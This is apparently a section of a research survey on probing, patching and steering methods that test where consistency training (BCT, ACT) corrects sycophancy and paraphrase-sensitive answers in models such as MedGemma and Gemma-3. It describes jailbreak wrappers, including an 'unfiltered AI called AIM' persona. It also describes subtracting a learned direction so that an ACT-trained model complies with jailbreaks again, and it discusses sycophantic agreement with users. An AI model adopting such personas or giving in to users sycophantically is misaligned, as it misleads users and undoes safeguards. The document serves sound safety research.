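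## Probing layer by layer for what the model still encodes

The hidden states of two paraphrases can be close together and still be easy to tell apart, because a distance adds up the differences in all directions, and a small but reliable difference in one direction may barely change the total. Researchers look for such a difference by training a probe, a small classifier, on the model's hidden states while keeping the model's weights fixed.

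*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses the common form, logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a label from a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates:

*p*(label = 1 | *h*) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and training the probe sets *w* and *b*. If the probe is highly accurate on new prompts, the hidden states at that layer contain information about the label in a simple form.

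### One probe for the wording and one for the answer

For the questions about chest X-rays, the procedure could look like this:

1. Collect several hundred yes/no questions, each in the forms "Is there X?" and "Is X present?" For wrapped prompts, use each question with and without the cue.
2. Run them all through the untrained model and each trained copy, and record the hidden state at the last prompt token after every layer.
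3. Divide the questions into a training part and a test part, keeping both wordings of a question in the same part.
4. At each layer, train one probe to tell which wording the prompt used.
5. Train another probe to predict the answer that the model is about to give, using only one of the wordings. Then check whether it predicts the same answer from the other wording.

The last prompt token is the same in both wordings, so before the first layer the wording probe can do no better than chance.

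This position suits models that answer immediately, but not models that reason first. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that probes at the last prompt token of several reasoning models predicted whether the model would agree with the user with 55–68% accuracy, only slightly better than chance. Accuracy was 8 to 18 percentage points higher at the points in the reasoning where the agreement formed. For such models, the answer probe also needs hidden states from the reasoning.

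If a probe can't recover the wording from the middle layers onward in the trained model, but can in the untrained one, training has probably merged the two wordings. If the wording stays recoverable through the last layer while the answer probe gives the same answer for both wordings, the model still represents them separately. In that case, the layer where the two predicted answers start to agree suggests whether the correction happens midway or late, as in the earlier table of predictions.

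The comparison with the untrained model is essential because some wordings may be hard to tell apart even before training. For example, Cheng and Kriegeskorte's rewordings already had much the same effect on most of Llama's layers. The ACT copy is again a useful check, because if a cue probe works as well on it as on the untrained model, the probe may be too sensitive to detect merging.

### How a probe can miss convergence

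Suppose the hidden states for each wording form a bell curve around their own average. The two averages are a distance *D* apart, and along that direction both curves have a standard deviation of *s*. A probe that uses this direction can achieve an accuracy of at most

Φ(*D* / 2*s*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *s* = 0.2 and *D* = 4, the accuracy is practically 100%. If training reduces *D* to 1, the wordings have lost three quarters of the distance between them, but the accuracy is still 99.4%. Even at *D* = 0.4, a tenth of the original distance, it is 84%.

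Experimenters should therefore report *D*/*s* along with the accuracy. The example also shows why a wording probe can stay above chance after paraphrases merge. A model with thousands of coordinates has many directions in which a probe can detect a small remaining trace of the wording.

### Safeguards against misleading probes

Probes can score well for reasons mostly unrelated to what a model has learned. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) trained probes to label parts of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an early Google language model. The probes scored 97.5 out of 100 on BERT and about 84 on a copy with random weights, so only the difference of 13 or 14 points reflects what BERT had learned.

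A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. For the answer probe, the experimenter assigns each question a random yes-or-no label, the same for all its wordings, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. If the probe recovers the random labels from new wordings of the same questions, it has memorised a label for each question, whatever its wording. A probe trained on the real answers could do the same, so it must be tested on questions that were not in its training data.

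The wording probe has a different weakness, because it may detect the model's answer instead of the wording. Suppose the untrained model says yes to 80% of questions in one wording and 50% in the other. A probe that detects only the coming answer can identify the wording 65% of the time, by guessing the first wording for yes and the second for no. If training brings both wordings to 65% yes, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%, even though the model may encode the wording as before. Training and testing the probe only on prompts that the model answers the same way removes the problem. With wrapped prompts, the experimenter should also vary which option the user suggests.

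A probe also needs testing on wordings or cues that were not in its training data. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy about facts and about opinions using AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. All the probes scored above 0.90 on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on. When they were tested on the other kind, their scores fell by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B. A cue probe trained on one phrase, such as "I think the answer is B", could likewise fail on another phrase even though the model still encodes that the user has an opinion.

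A constant shift can cause a similar failure. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) applied probes to prompts without the persona instructions used in training, and found that removing the instructions moved all the hidden states by a large, constant amount. The analysis therefore also rescaled each set of hidden states using that set's own average and spread. Rescaling can keep a cue from pushing every prompt across an answer probe's threshold, but it may also remove a shift that later layers use, so it is best to report results with and without it.

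Each copy of the model needs its own newly trained probes to show whether it still encodes the information. Fine-tuning moves hidden states, so a probe trained on the model before fine-tuning can fail afterward because the information has moved to another direction. Running the old probe as well shows whether the information is still in the same place. Small differences in probe scores between copies mean little. In the experiments of Merchant and colleagues, scores varied by about 0.5 points when they retrained the probe and by about 0.7 when they repeated the fine-tuning.

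### Readable information need not be used

A model can also carry information that doesn't influence its answer. Before training any models, Gautam and colleagues combined up to 200 harmful requests with several jailbreak wrappers and measured how much the wrappers changed the vectors inside the attention blocks of three models. The changes were large but nearly the same size whether the model complied or refused. A probe could probably have detected the wrapper in either case.

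Information about a behaviour can be present in a model that does not show it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) mentions a study that used a probe on a base model's activations to predict which answers its instruction-tuned version would change in response to a cue. The probe may have detected uncertainty, since a model is more likely to change its answer on questions that are difficult for it.

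An erasure test checks whether the model uses the information. The experimenter removes it from the hidden states at one layer, lets the later layers run as usual, and looks at the answers. For the wording, let δ be the difference between the average hidden states of the two wordings. Replacing every hidden state *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·δ / δ·δ) δ

makes the two averages equal. A logistic probe trained on the new states then has nothing to work with. At *w* = 0, the slope of its loss depends only on the difference between the averages, which is now zero, and since the loss has a single minimum, the best probe ignores *h* altogether.

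If the trained model's answers stay the same after erasure, the later layers were not using the wording in this form. If the two wordings get different answers again, the model was using the wording to correct its answer. Removing a random direction that changes the hidden states by the same amount shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Even after erasure, the later layers may use traces that a linear probe cannot detect, because these layers are not linear, and they can also retrieve the wording from earlier positions. Erasing the wording after the model has corrected its answer may change nothing, so the test should cover several layers.

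### Probes for complying or refusing

Gautam and colleagues also trained probes on three untrained models, to predict whether a model would comply with a harmful request. They used a single request in a wrapper that casts the model as an unfiltered AI called AIM. Each model produced 100 replies with random sampling, and a judge model labelled each reply as complying or refusing. They trained the probes to predict this label from activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of the reply.

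The outcome was readable in Llama-3.1-8B, mainly in the late layers, and in Gemma-3-12B, mainly in the early to middle layers. It was much less readable in Mistral-7B, but Gautam and colleagues urge caution about that model because its replies were too unevenly split between the outcomes. For example, with 5 replies of one kind and 95 of the other, an uninformative probe's AUC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.13 by chance.

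The results are hard to interpret because all 100 runs start with the same prompt. The hidden states at the prompt tokens are identical in every run, so the runs can differ only through the words sampled so far. A reply that begins "I cannot" is easy to classify from those words alone. The signal in Gemma's early layers might therefore reflect little more than which tokens came just before, while the signal in Llama's late layers may reflect the next word. A classifier trained only on the text of the reply would test this explanation. *Sycophantic Anchors* includes such a comparison.

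Gautam and colleagues do not describe a held-out set or a control task. A linear probe can separate almost any labelling of 100 distinct points in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama's hidden states, so its score on the runs it was trained on would not show what the model encodes. Even a random split into training and test sets could mislead, because two replies that start with the same words have the same hidden states up to the point where they differ, and copies of those states could end up in both sets.

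The experiment used only one prompt, but it shows that an outcome can become readable at different depths in different models, so an experimenter should probe every layer. None of these models had undergone consistency training, so the experiment does not show whether such training makes the representations of paraphrases converge or corrects the answer in later layers.

### How deep ordinary fine-tuning reaches

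Studies of ordinary fine-tuning give some idea of what to expect, since BCT uses the same next-token loss. Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT model on three tasks. Training on reading comprehension, or on judging whether one sentence follows from another, changed the hidden states mainly in the top layers, while training on sentence structure changed them from about layer 5 upwards. Grammatical information remained readable after all three. The hidden states stayed close to the original model's on sentences unlike the training data, and the same could happen with wordings missing from a consistency-training set.

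*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart but largely kept the original arrangement of the data. If consistency training works the same way, questions whose answer is yes would separate more clearly from questions whose answer is no, but the differences between paraphrases would mostly remain.

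Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They took a model that could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count another letter, using strings where the new letter always occurred a fixed number of times more than the old one. The model could solve this by counting the old letter and adding a constant. Jain and colleagues call such a minimal addition to an existing ability a wrapper (unrelated to wrapped prompts). They often found the wrapper in a few components in the latter half of the network. A linear probe could still recover the original model's output, and removing a few weights or neurons could restore the old behaviour.

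In MedGemma, a wrapper would mean that the trained model still computes a no to "Is pleural fluid present?" and later turns it into a yes. A third probe could test this by predicting the *untrained* model's answer from the trained model's hidden states. It should include only questions where the two models disagree, because on the others the old and new answers are the same.

Newer studies of larger models also find that fine-tuning changes mostly the layers near the output. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in the OLMo2 family (1 to 32 billion parameters) and in Mistral-7B. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the CKA similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the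 Change* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that differed most from the original at the third-to-last layer. Rewording the 150 test prompts gave almost the same pattern of change across layers (a correlation of 0.99), though this does not mean that the original and reworded prompts had the same hidden states.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

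### A large late change can start earlier

These profiles show where two models differ most, but the difference may start in an earlier layer. A change in layer 10 stays in the residual stream through layer 30 unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose fine-tuning changes the output of each of 32 layers by a vector of length 1, and these vectors point in unrelated directions. The total change is then about 1 after the first layer, 4 after the sixteenth and 5.7 after the last, although every layer contributed equally.

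Differences that simply accumulated across layers would rise gradually, without the sharp change that Zhao and colleagues found near the end. But the last layers also turn the hidden state into a prediction of the next token, so a correction in the middle layers that changes that token may still produce the largest difference at the end. To see what one block contributes, an experimenter can give its trained and untrained versions the same input and compare their outputs.

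Other results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that the middle layers matter. They trained adapters in only one part of a model at a time and tested it on school mathematics. In OLMo2-7B, adapters in one middle fifth of the layers gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% with adapters in all layers. In OLMo2-1B, adapters in only the top fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. So the layers that changed most were not the best ones to train, at least for mathematics.

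Li and colleagues estimated which connections inside the fine-tuned models mattered most for each task by approximating how the output would change if a connection carried the signal from a corrupted input. The layers with the most important connections were often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. This is a good reason not to treat the size of a change as a measure of its importance. It doesn't prove that the useful changes were elsewhere, because a fine-tuned model also depends on components that already worked well before training and didn't need to change.

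### What this suggests for consistency training

If output-level consistency training behaves like ordinary fine-tuning, the early layers should change little, probes should still recover the wording through the middle layers, and the hidden states should differ most from those of the model before this training near the end. That would make a later correction more likely than early merging of the paraphrases. It would also fit the results of Fierro and colleagues, who found no sign that instruction tuning improved how LLaMA's early layers represent a relation. These studies can't show whether the correction happens midway or late, for the reasons above.

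The comparison is imperfect because all these studies measure drift from the original model, not the gap between two prompts inside one model. A slight change in a layer can narrow that gap if the change is along the direction that separates the two wordings.

Ordinary fine-tuning also often teaches a new style or format, which may explain some of the change in the last layers. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that, in models that control robots, switching from discrete action tokens to continuous numbers changed the final third of the network more than switching between sets of training tasks did. BCT trains a model on its own replies, so the format hardly changes, and the last layers may change less than in ordinary fine-tuning.

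The adapters could also affect which layers change. In protein models, *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) found that QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision, often left the early layers closer to the original than full fine-tuning did. The layers where the two methods diverged depended on the model. In language models, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the layers most critical to fine-tuning also seemed to depend on the model before fine-tuning, and were much the same across datasets. A result from one model family may therefore not carry over to another.

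The task itself may also require deeper changes. Training on sentence structure changed more of BERT than the other two tasks did, and recognising that two wordings mean the same thing may depend on middle layers as well. Ignoring a cue may require changes only in the layers that detect it. The depth of the change could differ between cues and paraphrases even in the same model, so each needs its own probes.

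## Patching and steering to find where the change acts

Distances and probes describe hidden states, but they can't show which ones the model uses to produce its answer. Activation patching can test this by replacing a hidden state with one from another run and checking whether the answer changes, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains.

### Patching between prompts and between models

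*PatchLens* (2026) uses an example to explain patching between prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the hidden states from the first run, then repeats the second run but replaces the state at one layer and position with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts.

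*Test, then Route* (2026) measures the effect as a share of the difference between the two original runs:

*R* = (*m*_patched − *m*_target) / (*m*_source − *m*_target)

Here *m* is the score for one answer minus the score for the other. The source run supplies the state, and the target run receives it. *R* is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it carries over the whole difference in *m*. For MedGemma's two questions about pleural fluid, *m* is 8.75 in the source run and −0.625 in the target run, so the answer changes from no to yes once *R* passes 0.07. Experimenters should therefore report *R* as well as the number of changed answers. A patch can also disrupt the model so badly that neither answer is likely, so *Test, then Route* counts a change only if the two answers together keep at least 30% of the probability.

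Patching between models runs the same prompt through the trained and untrained models and copies a hidden state from the trained model into the untrained one. This shows by which layer the state contains enough of the training's effect to change the answer. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that it does not show which weights produced the effect, because the state also contains changes made in earlier layers.

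Most experiments patch only the last prompt token, which makes late layers look important in almost any model. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that patching a single position in layers 0 to 17 changed the probability of the relevant word by less than 0.01, because later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. The same kind of patch in layer 27 changed it by 0.38. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) also found that the most effective position to patch moves from the subject of the sentence to the final token in deeper layers. After the last layer, the next token depends only on the final token's state, so copying that state copies the answer, however the model arrived at it. The earliest layer with a clear effect is therefore more informative than the layer with the largest effect. But it only indicates the depth by which the information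 is in place, and *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) notes that such patches cannot identify the attention blocks that brought it there.

### Copying clean states into a wrapped run

When Irpan and colleagues copied clean states into the untrained Gemma 2 2B at every layer, its avoidance of the suggested answer rose from 49% to 86%. Patching only layer 20 of 26 raised it to 65%, a little over two fifths of the full gain.

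The 86% is probably the best rate possible. After ACT, copies of this model answered 59–60% of plain questions correctly. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would pick any particular one about 14% of the time even without a suggestion. Patching every layer may therefore have removed nearly all of the bias.

The interpretation of the layer 20 result depends on which positions were patched. Irpan and colleagues write that they patched every position in the prompt, but the caption of their diagram mentions only the tokens that both prompts end with. If they patched every position at layer 20, the remaining layers received the same states as in the clean run, so the first token of the reply should have been the same as when every layer was patched. Any remaining bias would then have entered at later reply tokens, which can still read the cue from the lower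 layers. If they patched only the shared ending, layers 21 to 26 could also read the cue from its own tokens and bias the answer again. Correcting one layer would then not be enough unless later layers also stopped reading the cue.

The patching experiment shows that matching hidden states is enough to remove the bias. But the patched model had no consistency training, so we can't conclude from this experiment that a model trained with BCT matches them.

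Irpan and colleagues also trained this model with ACT while updating only the second half of its layers:

| Layers trained with ACT | Avoids the suggested answer | Accuracy on MMLU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.0% | 58.6% | 0.612 |
| Second half | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.600 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the circuitry behind sycophancy is not confined to the later layers. But training the later layers alone achieved nearly three quarters of the gain, measured from the 49% in the patching experiment, with slightly better accuracy.

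The same experiment with BCT would be more useful here. If BCT trains only the last few layers of a copy, it cannot merge two wordings before those layers. If that copy became as consistent as one with all layers trained, consistent answers would not require earlier merging, though the fully trained copy might still merge the wordings early.

### Correction directions in Gemma-3-4B

Gautam and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of BCT with activation-level training. They ran Gemma-3-4B and its four trained copies on 300 MMLU questions, with and without a suggested wrong answer, and recorded activations at the last prompt token. For each method they computed the correction direction:

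Δ = average over prompts of [*h*_trained − *h*_untrained]

They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, averaging over prompts that the untrained model got wrong and at least one trained copy got right. At layer 13 of 34, the directions for ACT, MLPCT and AttCT had an average cosine of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. BCT's direction had a cosine near zero with theirs. In the MLP output at layer 28, BCT's direction pointed partly opposite to the other three, with cosines between −0.22 and −0.45. Random vectors with 2,560 coordinates typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, so the negative values are unlikely to be due to chance.

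The three activation-level methods agree, which is unsurprising because they all push the model towards the same clean run. If *c*₀ and *w*₀ are the untrained model's clean and wrapped states, successful ACT training moves the wrapped state by roughly *c*₀ − *w*₀, the reverse of the cue's effect.

This also suggests what a negative cosine for BCT would mean. If training moves the wrapped state by Δ, its squared distance from the old clean state becomes

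‖*w*₀ + Δ − *c*₀‖² = ‖*w*₀ − *c*₀‖² + 2Δ·(*w*₀ − *c*₀) + ‖Δ‖².

If a shift points partly against ACT's shift, it points partly along *w*₀ − *c*₀, so the middle term is positive and the distance grows. This fits the rise in activation distance that Irpan and colleagues saw under BCT, although the negative cosines come from the MLP output, not the residual stream.

However, this distance, like the ACT loss, is measured from the *untrained* model's clean state, so drift may explain the rise. Gautam and colleagues ran the questions with and without the suggestion, but they do not report how much closer together or farther apart each copy moved the two versions.

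### The linear fit

Gautam and colleagues next asked whether the change in one part of a layer predicts the change in another. For each prompt and method, they tried to predict the change in the MLP output at layer 13 from the change in the attention output at the same layer:

Δ_MLP = *A* Δ_attention + *b*

They fitted the matrix *A* and the vector *b* to 96 examples from 32 prompts and the three activation-level methods, and the fit was strong. The same kind of formula explained only 20% of the variance for a copy trained on ordinary instructions. BCT's own fit was high overall but lower when averaged over individual coordinates. They conclude that the three activation-level methods share a single linear pathway and that BCT uses the same pathway with more noise.

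The fit is weak evidence for a special pathway. *A* has about 6.5 million entries, enough to fit any 96 distinct examples almost perfectly unless they are constrained. Gautam and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large entries, but they do not describe a test on new prompts. The penalty also affects small shifts more than large ones. With a single input whose squared values sum to *s*² and a penalty λ, ridge regression recovers only *s*²/(*s*² + λ) of the true slope. The control copy may therefore have fitted badly because its shifts were small.

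A nearly linear relation would be unsurprising anyway, because the MLP block takes the attention block's output as input, training did not change the MLP block's weights, and most smooth functions are nearly linear over small changes.

### Blocking the shift

The blocking test used the untrained model and 32 prompts:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the margin between the correct answer and the suggested one.
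2. Run it again with one method's correction direction added at an early site, and record how far this shifts the residual stream at every later layer.
3. Run it a third time with the direction added, but subtract the recorded shift at one later layer.

The share of the steering effect that disappears in the third run is

mediated fraction = (effect without blocking − effect with blocking) / effect without blocking.

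It was close to 1 at the intermediate layers for all four methods. Gautam and colleagues conclude that BCT writes into the same residual stream as the other methods but makes a different correction, and that it isn't a fix near the output.

The test's design almost guarantees this result. Subtracting the whole recorded shift restores the exact state from the first run, so the later layers repeat the same computation. The effect could bypass this subtraction only through other token positions. If the direction was added only at the last prompt token, it cannot affect any other prompt position, so the mediated fraction must be 1 for any vector with an effect, even a random one.

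Steering also gives little evidence of where BCT acts, because the experimenters chose where to add the direction. A late correction, extracted from a late layer, would never pass through layer 16. To distinguish a mid-layer correction from a late one, an experimenter should remove the shift at layer 16 of the *trained* model, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the suggested wrong answer returns.

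Another steering experiment by Gautam and colleagues gives better evidence that the activation-level methods make similar changes. They added each direction at one site and measured the shift it caused at a later one, for 19 pairs of sites between layers 12 and 25. The directions from ACT, MLPCT and AttCT caused similar shifts. The shifts from random vectors of the same length and from the ordinary instruction tuning direction did not resemble these, and BCT's shifts mostly did not resemble those from the other directions. The exception was when both sites were in the residual stream, where every direction scored highly because an added vector stays in the running sum.

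At some sites, the largest change that BCT's direction caused in the margin also had the opposite sign to the change caused by the activation-level directions. If those directions favour the correct answer, as one would expect from methods that removed the bias, BCT's direction favours the suggested wrong answer at those sites. It may therefore differ from the other directions without correcting the bias.

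### The single patch at layer 26

In the last experiment, Gautam and colleagues patched single activations from each trained copy into the untrained model on the same prompt. Patching in one residual-stream state from the ACT copy, taken at layer 26, corrected 78% of the answers that the untrained model got wrong and the activation-level copies got right.

Layer 26 is more than three quarters of the way through the model, although Gautam and colleagues call this a "mid-layer" activation in their main text and describe a shared mid-layer correction in their conference abstract. Across the experiments that copied activations, early layers gave little of the recovery and layers 22 to 32 gave most of it, as one would expect if the answer reaches the last token only in those later layers. This patch leaves out the earlier processing of the question's own tokens, which ACT may still have changed.

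High recovery at a single layer also occurs after other kinds of fine-tuning. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying 16 directions of a fine-tuned model's states into its base model at layer 18 recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

States from the BCT copy gave only marginal improvements, probably because the BCT copy usually gave the wrong answer on these prompts too. The prompts were selected because activation-level training had succeeded on them, and BCT had hardly changed this model's bias rate on MMLU. BCT could instead store its correction in a form the untrained layers can't use, but this seems less likely because at layer 32 only one layer remains, so a state from there should carry most of a model's answer.

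These results don't show whether successful BCT makes a different correction, or whether it acts in the middle or late layers. If the BCT copy matched ACT's behaviour, its late states should correct most answers when patched into the untrained model. The Llama result from Gupta and colleagues is still the better hint that BCT works partly in later layers.

### Exchanging the lower and upper layers of two models

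A change in the upper layers may work by itself or depend on changes that training made lower down. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests this by combining the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of another. If *B* is the base model, *D* is the fine-tuned one, and *Y*(lower, upper) is the margin for the fine-tuned model's answer, the upper layers' effects after each set of lower layers are

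Δ_B = *Y*(*B*, *D*) − *Y*(*B*, *B*)

Δ_D = *Y*(*D*, *D*) − *Y*(*D*, *B*).

The difference between them, *C* = Δ_D − Δ_B, is large if the new upper layers depend on the new lower layers. Zhou replaces the states at all positions, so the test works even if the information hasn't reached the last token.

In OpenMath2, a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics, the upper layers worked about equally well with either set of lower layers, raising the margin by 3.43 after the base model's and by 3.28 after their own. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, however, the upper layers raised the margin by an average of 0.76 after the base model's lower layers and 2.44 after their own. Training had changed the upper layers in all of these models, so finding a change there would not have shown whether their effect depended on the trained lower layers.

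Zhou then trained pairs of LoRA copies, with both copies in a pair learning the same replies, such as a plain answer or the same answer in JSON. One copy received the request for the format in ordinary language and the other received it as an invented code word. Training on code words raised *C* by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, relative to training on ordinary requests. The work was divided differently between the layers of the two copies, even though they had learned the same replies.

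BCT could therefore act in different layers for cues and for paraphrases, even if the target replies are the same. Zhou suggests that a base model already interprets familiar instructions but must learn to interpret a new code. If that is right, training on paraphrases the model already understands would change its lower layers little, and the correction would more likely happen in later layers. Zhou did not test consistency training, but the method would suit the BCT and ACT copies. A large Δ_B for the BCT copy would show that its upper layers can correct the answer without the paraphrases merging in the lower layers.

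### Steering with a direction from ACT

Shah and colleagues extracted a direction from models they had trained with ACT to refuse jailbreaks. At each layer, they averaged the shift in activations from the untrained to the trained model over the roughly six closing tokens that the prompts share, and scaled the result to length 1. They added α times this direction in the later layers of the untrained model to see whether it would start refusing jailbreaks, and subtracted it from the ACT-trained model to see whether it would start complying.

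In Qwen3-8B, steering made the untrained model refuse more jailbreaks and the ACT copy refuse fewer. Without steering, the untrained model refused about 1% of the jailbreaks and the ACT copy about 96%. At α = 5 the rates were 61% and 58%, and at α = 10 they were almost exactly the reverse of the unsteered rates. The table gives the strongest usable setting for each model.

| Model | α | Untrained model plus direction: jailbreaks refused | ACT copy minus direction: jailbreaks refused | Untrained model plus direction: harmless requests refused |
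|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 56.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10 | 72.4% | 5.1% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 10 | 33.7% | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 400 | 53.2% | no usable result | no usable result |

Shah and colleagues count only the two Qwen models as clear successes. Many of Phi-4-reasoning's replies were empty. In Gemma-4-E4B, adding the direction raised refusals from 7% to 34%, but subtracting it did not undo the defence. They suspect that better settings for each model would help.

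The results show that one direction is enough to control refusal in Qwen3-8B. They do not show that ACT normally works through a shift as large as α = 10, since Shah and colleagues don't report how that compares with the average shift from training. At α = 5, the direction caused no refusals of harmless requests, which suggests that it does more than make every prompt look harmful. But jailbreaks may start closer to the point of refusal, so the same shift moves more of them past it.

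Finding a refusal direction also does not show that two requests have the same internal representation, because they could differ in everything except the part that leads to refusal.

Shah and colleagues did not extract a direction from their BCT copies, and they cite Irpan and colleagues for the claim that BCT increases the distance between prompts. The only matching analysis of BCT is therefore the one by Gautam and colleagues, on a copy that may not have learned to ignore the cue. Phi-4-reasoning would be a better model for this analysis because both of its trained copies had learned to refuse fixed jailbreaks, which succeeded 30% of the time before training, 1% after ACT and never after BCT. The most direct test would be to subtract ACT's direction from the BCT copy. If the model then complied with the jailbreaks, the two defences would depend on a common direction.

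### Patching between paraphrases

Experiments that patch between rewordings of the same question have so far used models without consistency training, and their results differ sharply between models. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) altered prompts without changing their meaning. In Llama-3-8B, the alterations reversed 33.5% of the answers, and patching recovered 71.7% of these failures. In Mistral-7B, they reversed 45.1%, and patching recovered only 5.0%. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching recovered none. In the last two models, the difference between wordings seems to be spread over many layers or components, so no single patch transfers it. A patch between two paraphrases that has no effect therefore doesn't prove that the model represents them alike.

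*PSF-Med* (2026) patched a single internal feature between medical questions and their paraphrases in 158 cases where the answer had changed. This recovered an average of 44.8% of the difference in margin and reversed the answer in 15% of cases. Recovery was similar for pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and other findings, which suggests that the feature responds to a question's phrasing rather than its subject. Output-level training could therefore prevent many of these answer changes with one shared correction to such a feature, without otherwise making the model's internal representations of the two wordings more alike.

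Hidden states that look similar are not always interchangeable. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found that swapping GPT-2's final-layer states between two contexts changed its predictions, even though the states appeared similar. An experimenter who finds a small distance between the states of two paraphrases should therefore also test whether one state can replace the other.

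Patching states from the trained model into the model from before consistency training can test whether paraphrases have converged, because the earlier model's later layers have not learned to correct for differences between them. Swapping states within the trained model would not settle this. Once that model answers yes to both "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?", a swap will probably give yes too, whether the states have merged or the later layers correct for their differences.

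The experimenter runs the *untrained* model on "Is there pleural effusion?", which it answers correctly, and replaces the state of the last prompt token at one layer. The replacement comes from one of three runs:

1. The untrained model on "Is pleural fluid present?" This should push the answer towards no, and gives the margin *m*₁.
2. The BCT copy on "Is pleural fluid present?" This gives *m*₂.
3. The BCT copy on "Is there pleural effusion?" This gives *m*₃ and shows how much of the effect comes merely from crossing models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control, in which the input stays the same and only the model changes.

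The share of the difference between wordings that training has repaired by that layer is

*S* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) / (*m*₃ − *m*₁).

Suppose *m*₁ is 1 and *m*₃ is 8 at a middle layer. If *m*₂ is 7.5, then *S* is 0.93, and the BCT copy's state for the problematic wording already works almost as well as its state for the other wording. If *m*₂ is 2, then *S* is 0.14, and nearly all of the repair must happen later. Repeating the test at every layer shows where *S* rises. With late correction, *S* stays low until the last few layers. With early merging, it is high from the first layer where the patch has a clear effect. Where *m*₁ and *m*₃ are nearly equal, *S* is meaningless and should be left out.

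A rise in the middle layers could mean that the wordings merge there or that the model adds a correction while keeping them apart. The relative distance at the same layer helps distinguish the two, since it should fall clearly only if the wordings merge. The experimenter can also compare the full next-token distributions from the second and third patches, because a correction aimed at "yes" and "no" may leave other differences in place.

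The opposite combination can directly identify a late correction. If "Is pleural fluid present?" passes through the untrained model's lower layers and the BCT copy's upper layers, a yes means the upper layers can correct a state that has not merged with the other wording's. Both models process the same text, so the experimenter can replace the states at every position without aligning two sentences. Replacing every state also makes the test suitable for models like Mistral-7B, in which patching a single state recovers almost nothing.

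The experimenter should use question pairs on which the untrained model reliably changes its answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan built such a set for MedGemma, called FlipBank, and kept it separate from their training and test data. Choosing pairs on which the ACT copy succeeds would repeat the problem with the 78% figure. The experimenter should also run the same patches with the ACT copy and with the copy trained on ordinary instructions. Suppose the ACT copy's paraphrases have clearly converged, but *S* rises no earlier for it than for the BCT copy. Then the last prompt token is probably the wrong place to look, and the experimenter should exchange whole layers instead.

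## Behavioural tests of how deep the change goes

Without access to a model's hidden states, an experimenter can still train it on some wordings and test it on others. A correction tied to features of the training prompts may not activate on new wordings.

Failure on new wordings therefore suggests a narrow correction, although a poorly trained copy would fail too. Success is weaker evidence, since MedGemma might answer yes to every new wording of "Is there pleural effusion?" either because its early layers merge the wordings or because one general correction in its late layers covers them all. Suppose the chance of passing is 90% for a copy that merges wordings and 60% for one with a general correction. A pass then multiplies the odds of merging by only 1.5, while a fail divides them by 4.

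New wordings are more informative if they differ in kind from the training ones. After training on "Is there X?" and "Is X present?", the experimenter could ask the question in another language or embed it in a longer sentence. The test also needs questions that are worded similarly but mean something different. "Is there pericardial effusion?" differs by one word from the original but asks about fluid around the heart, and a model that always gives both questions the same answer has lost a distinction it needs.

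### A trigger phrase that also lost its paraphrases

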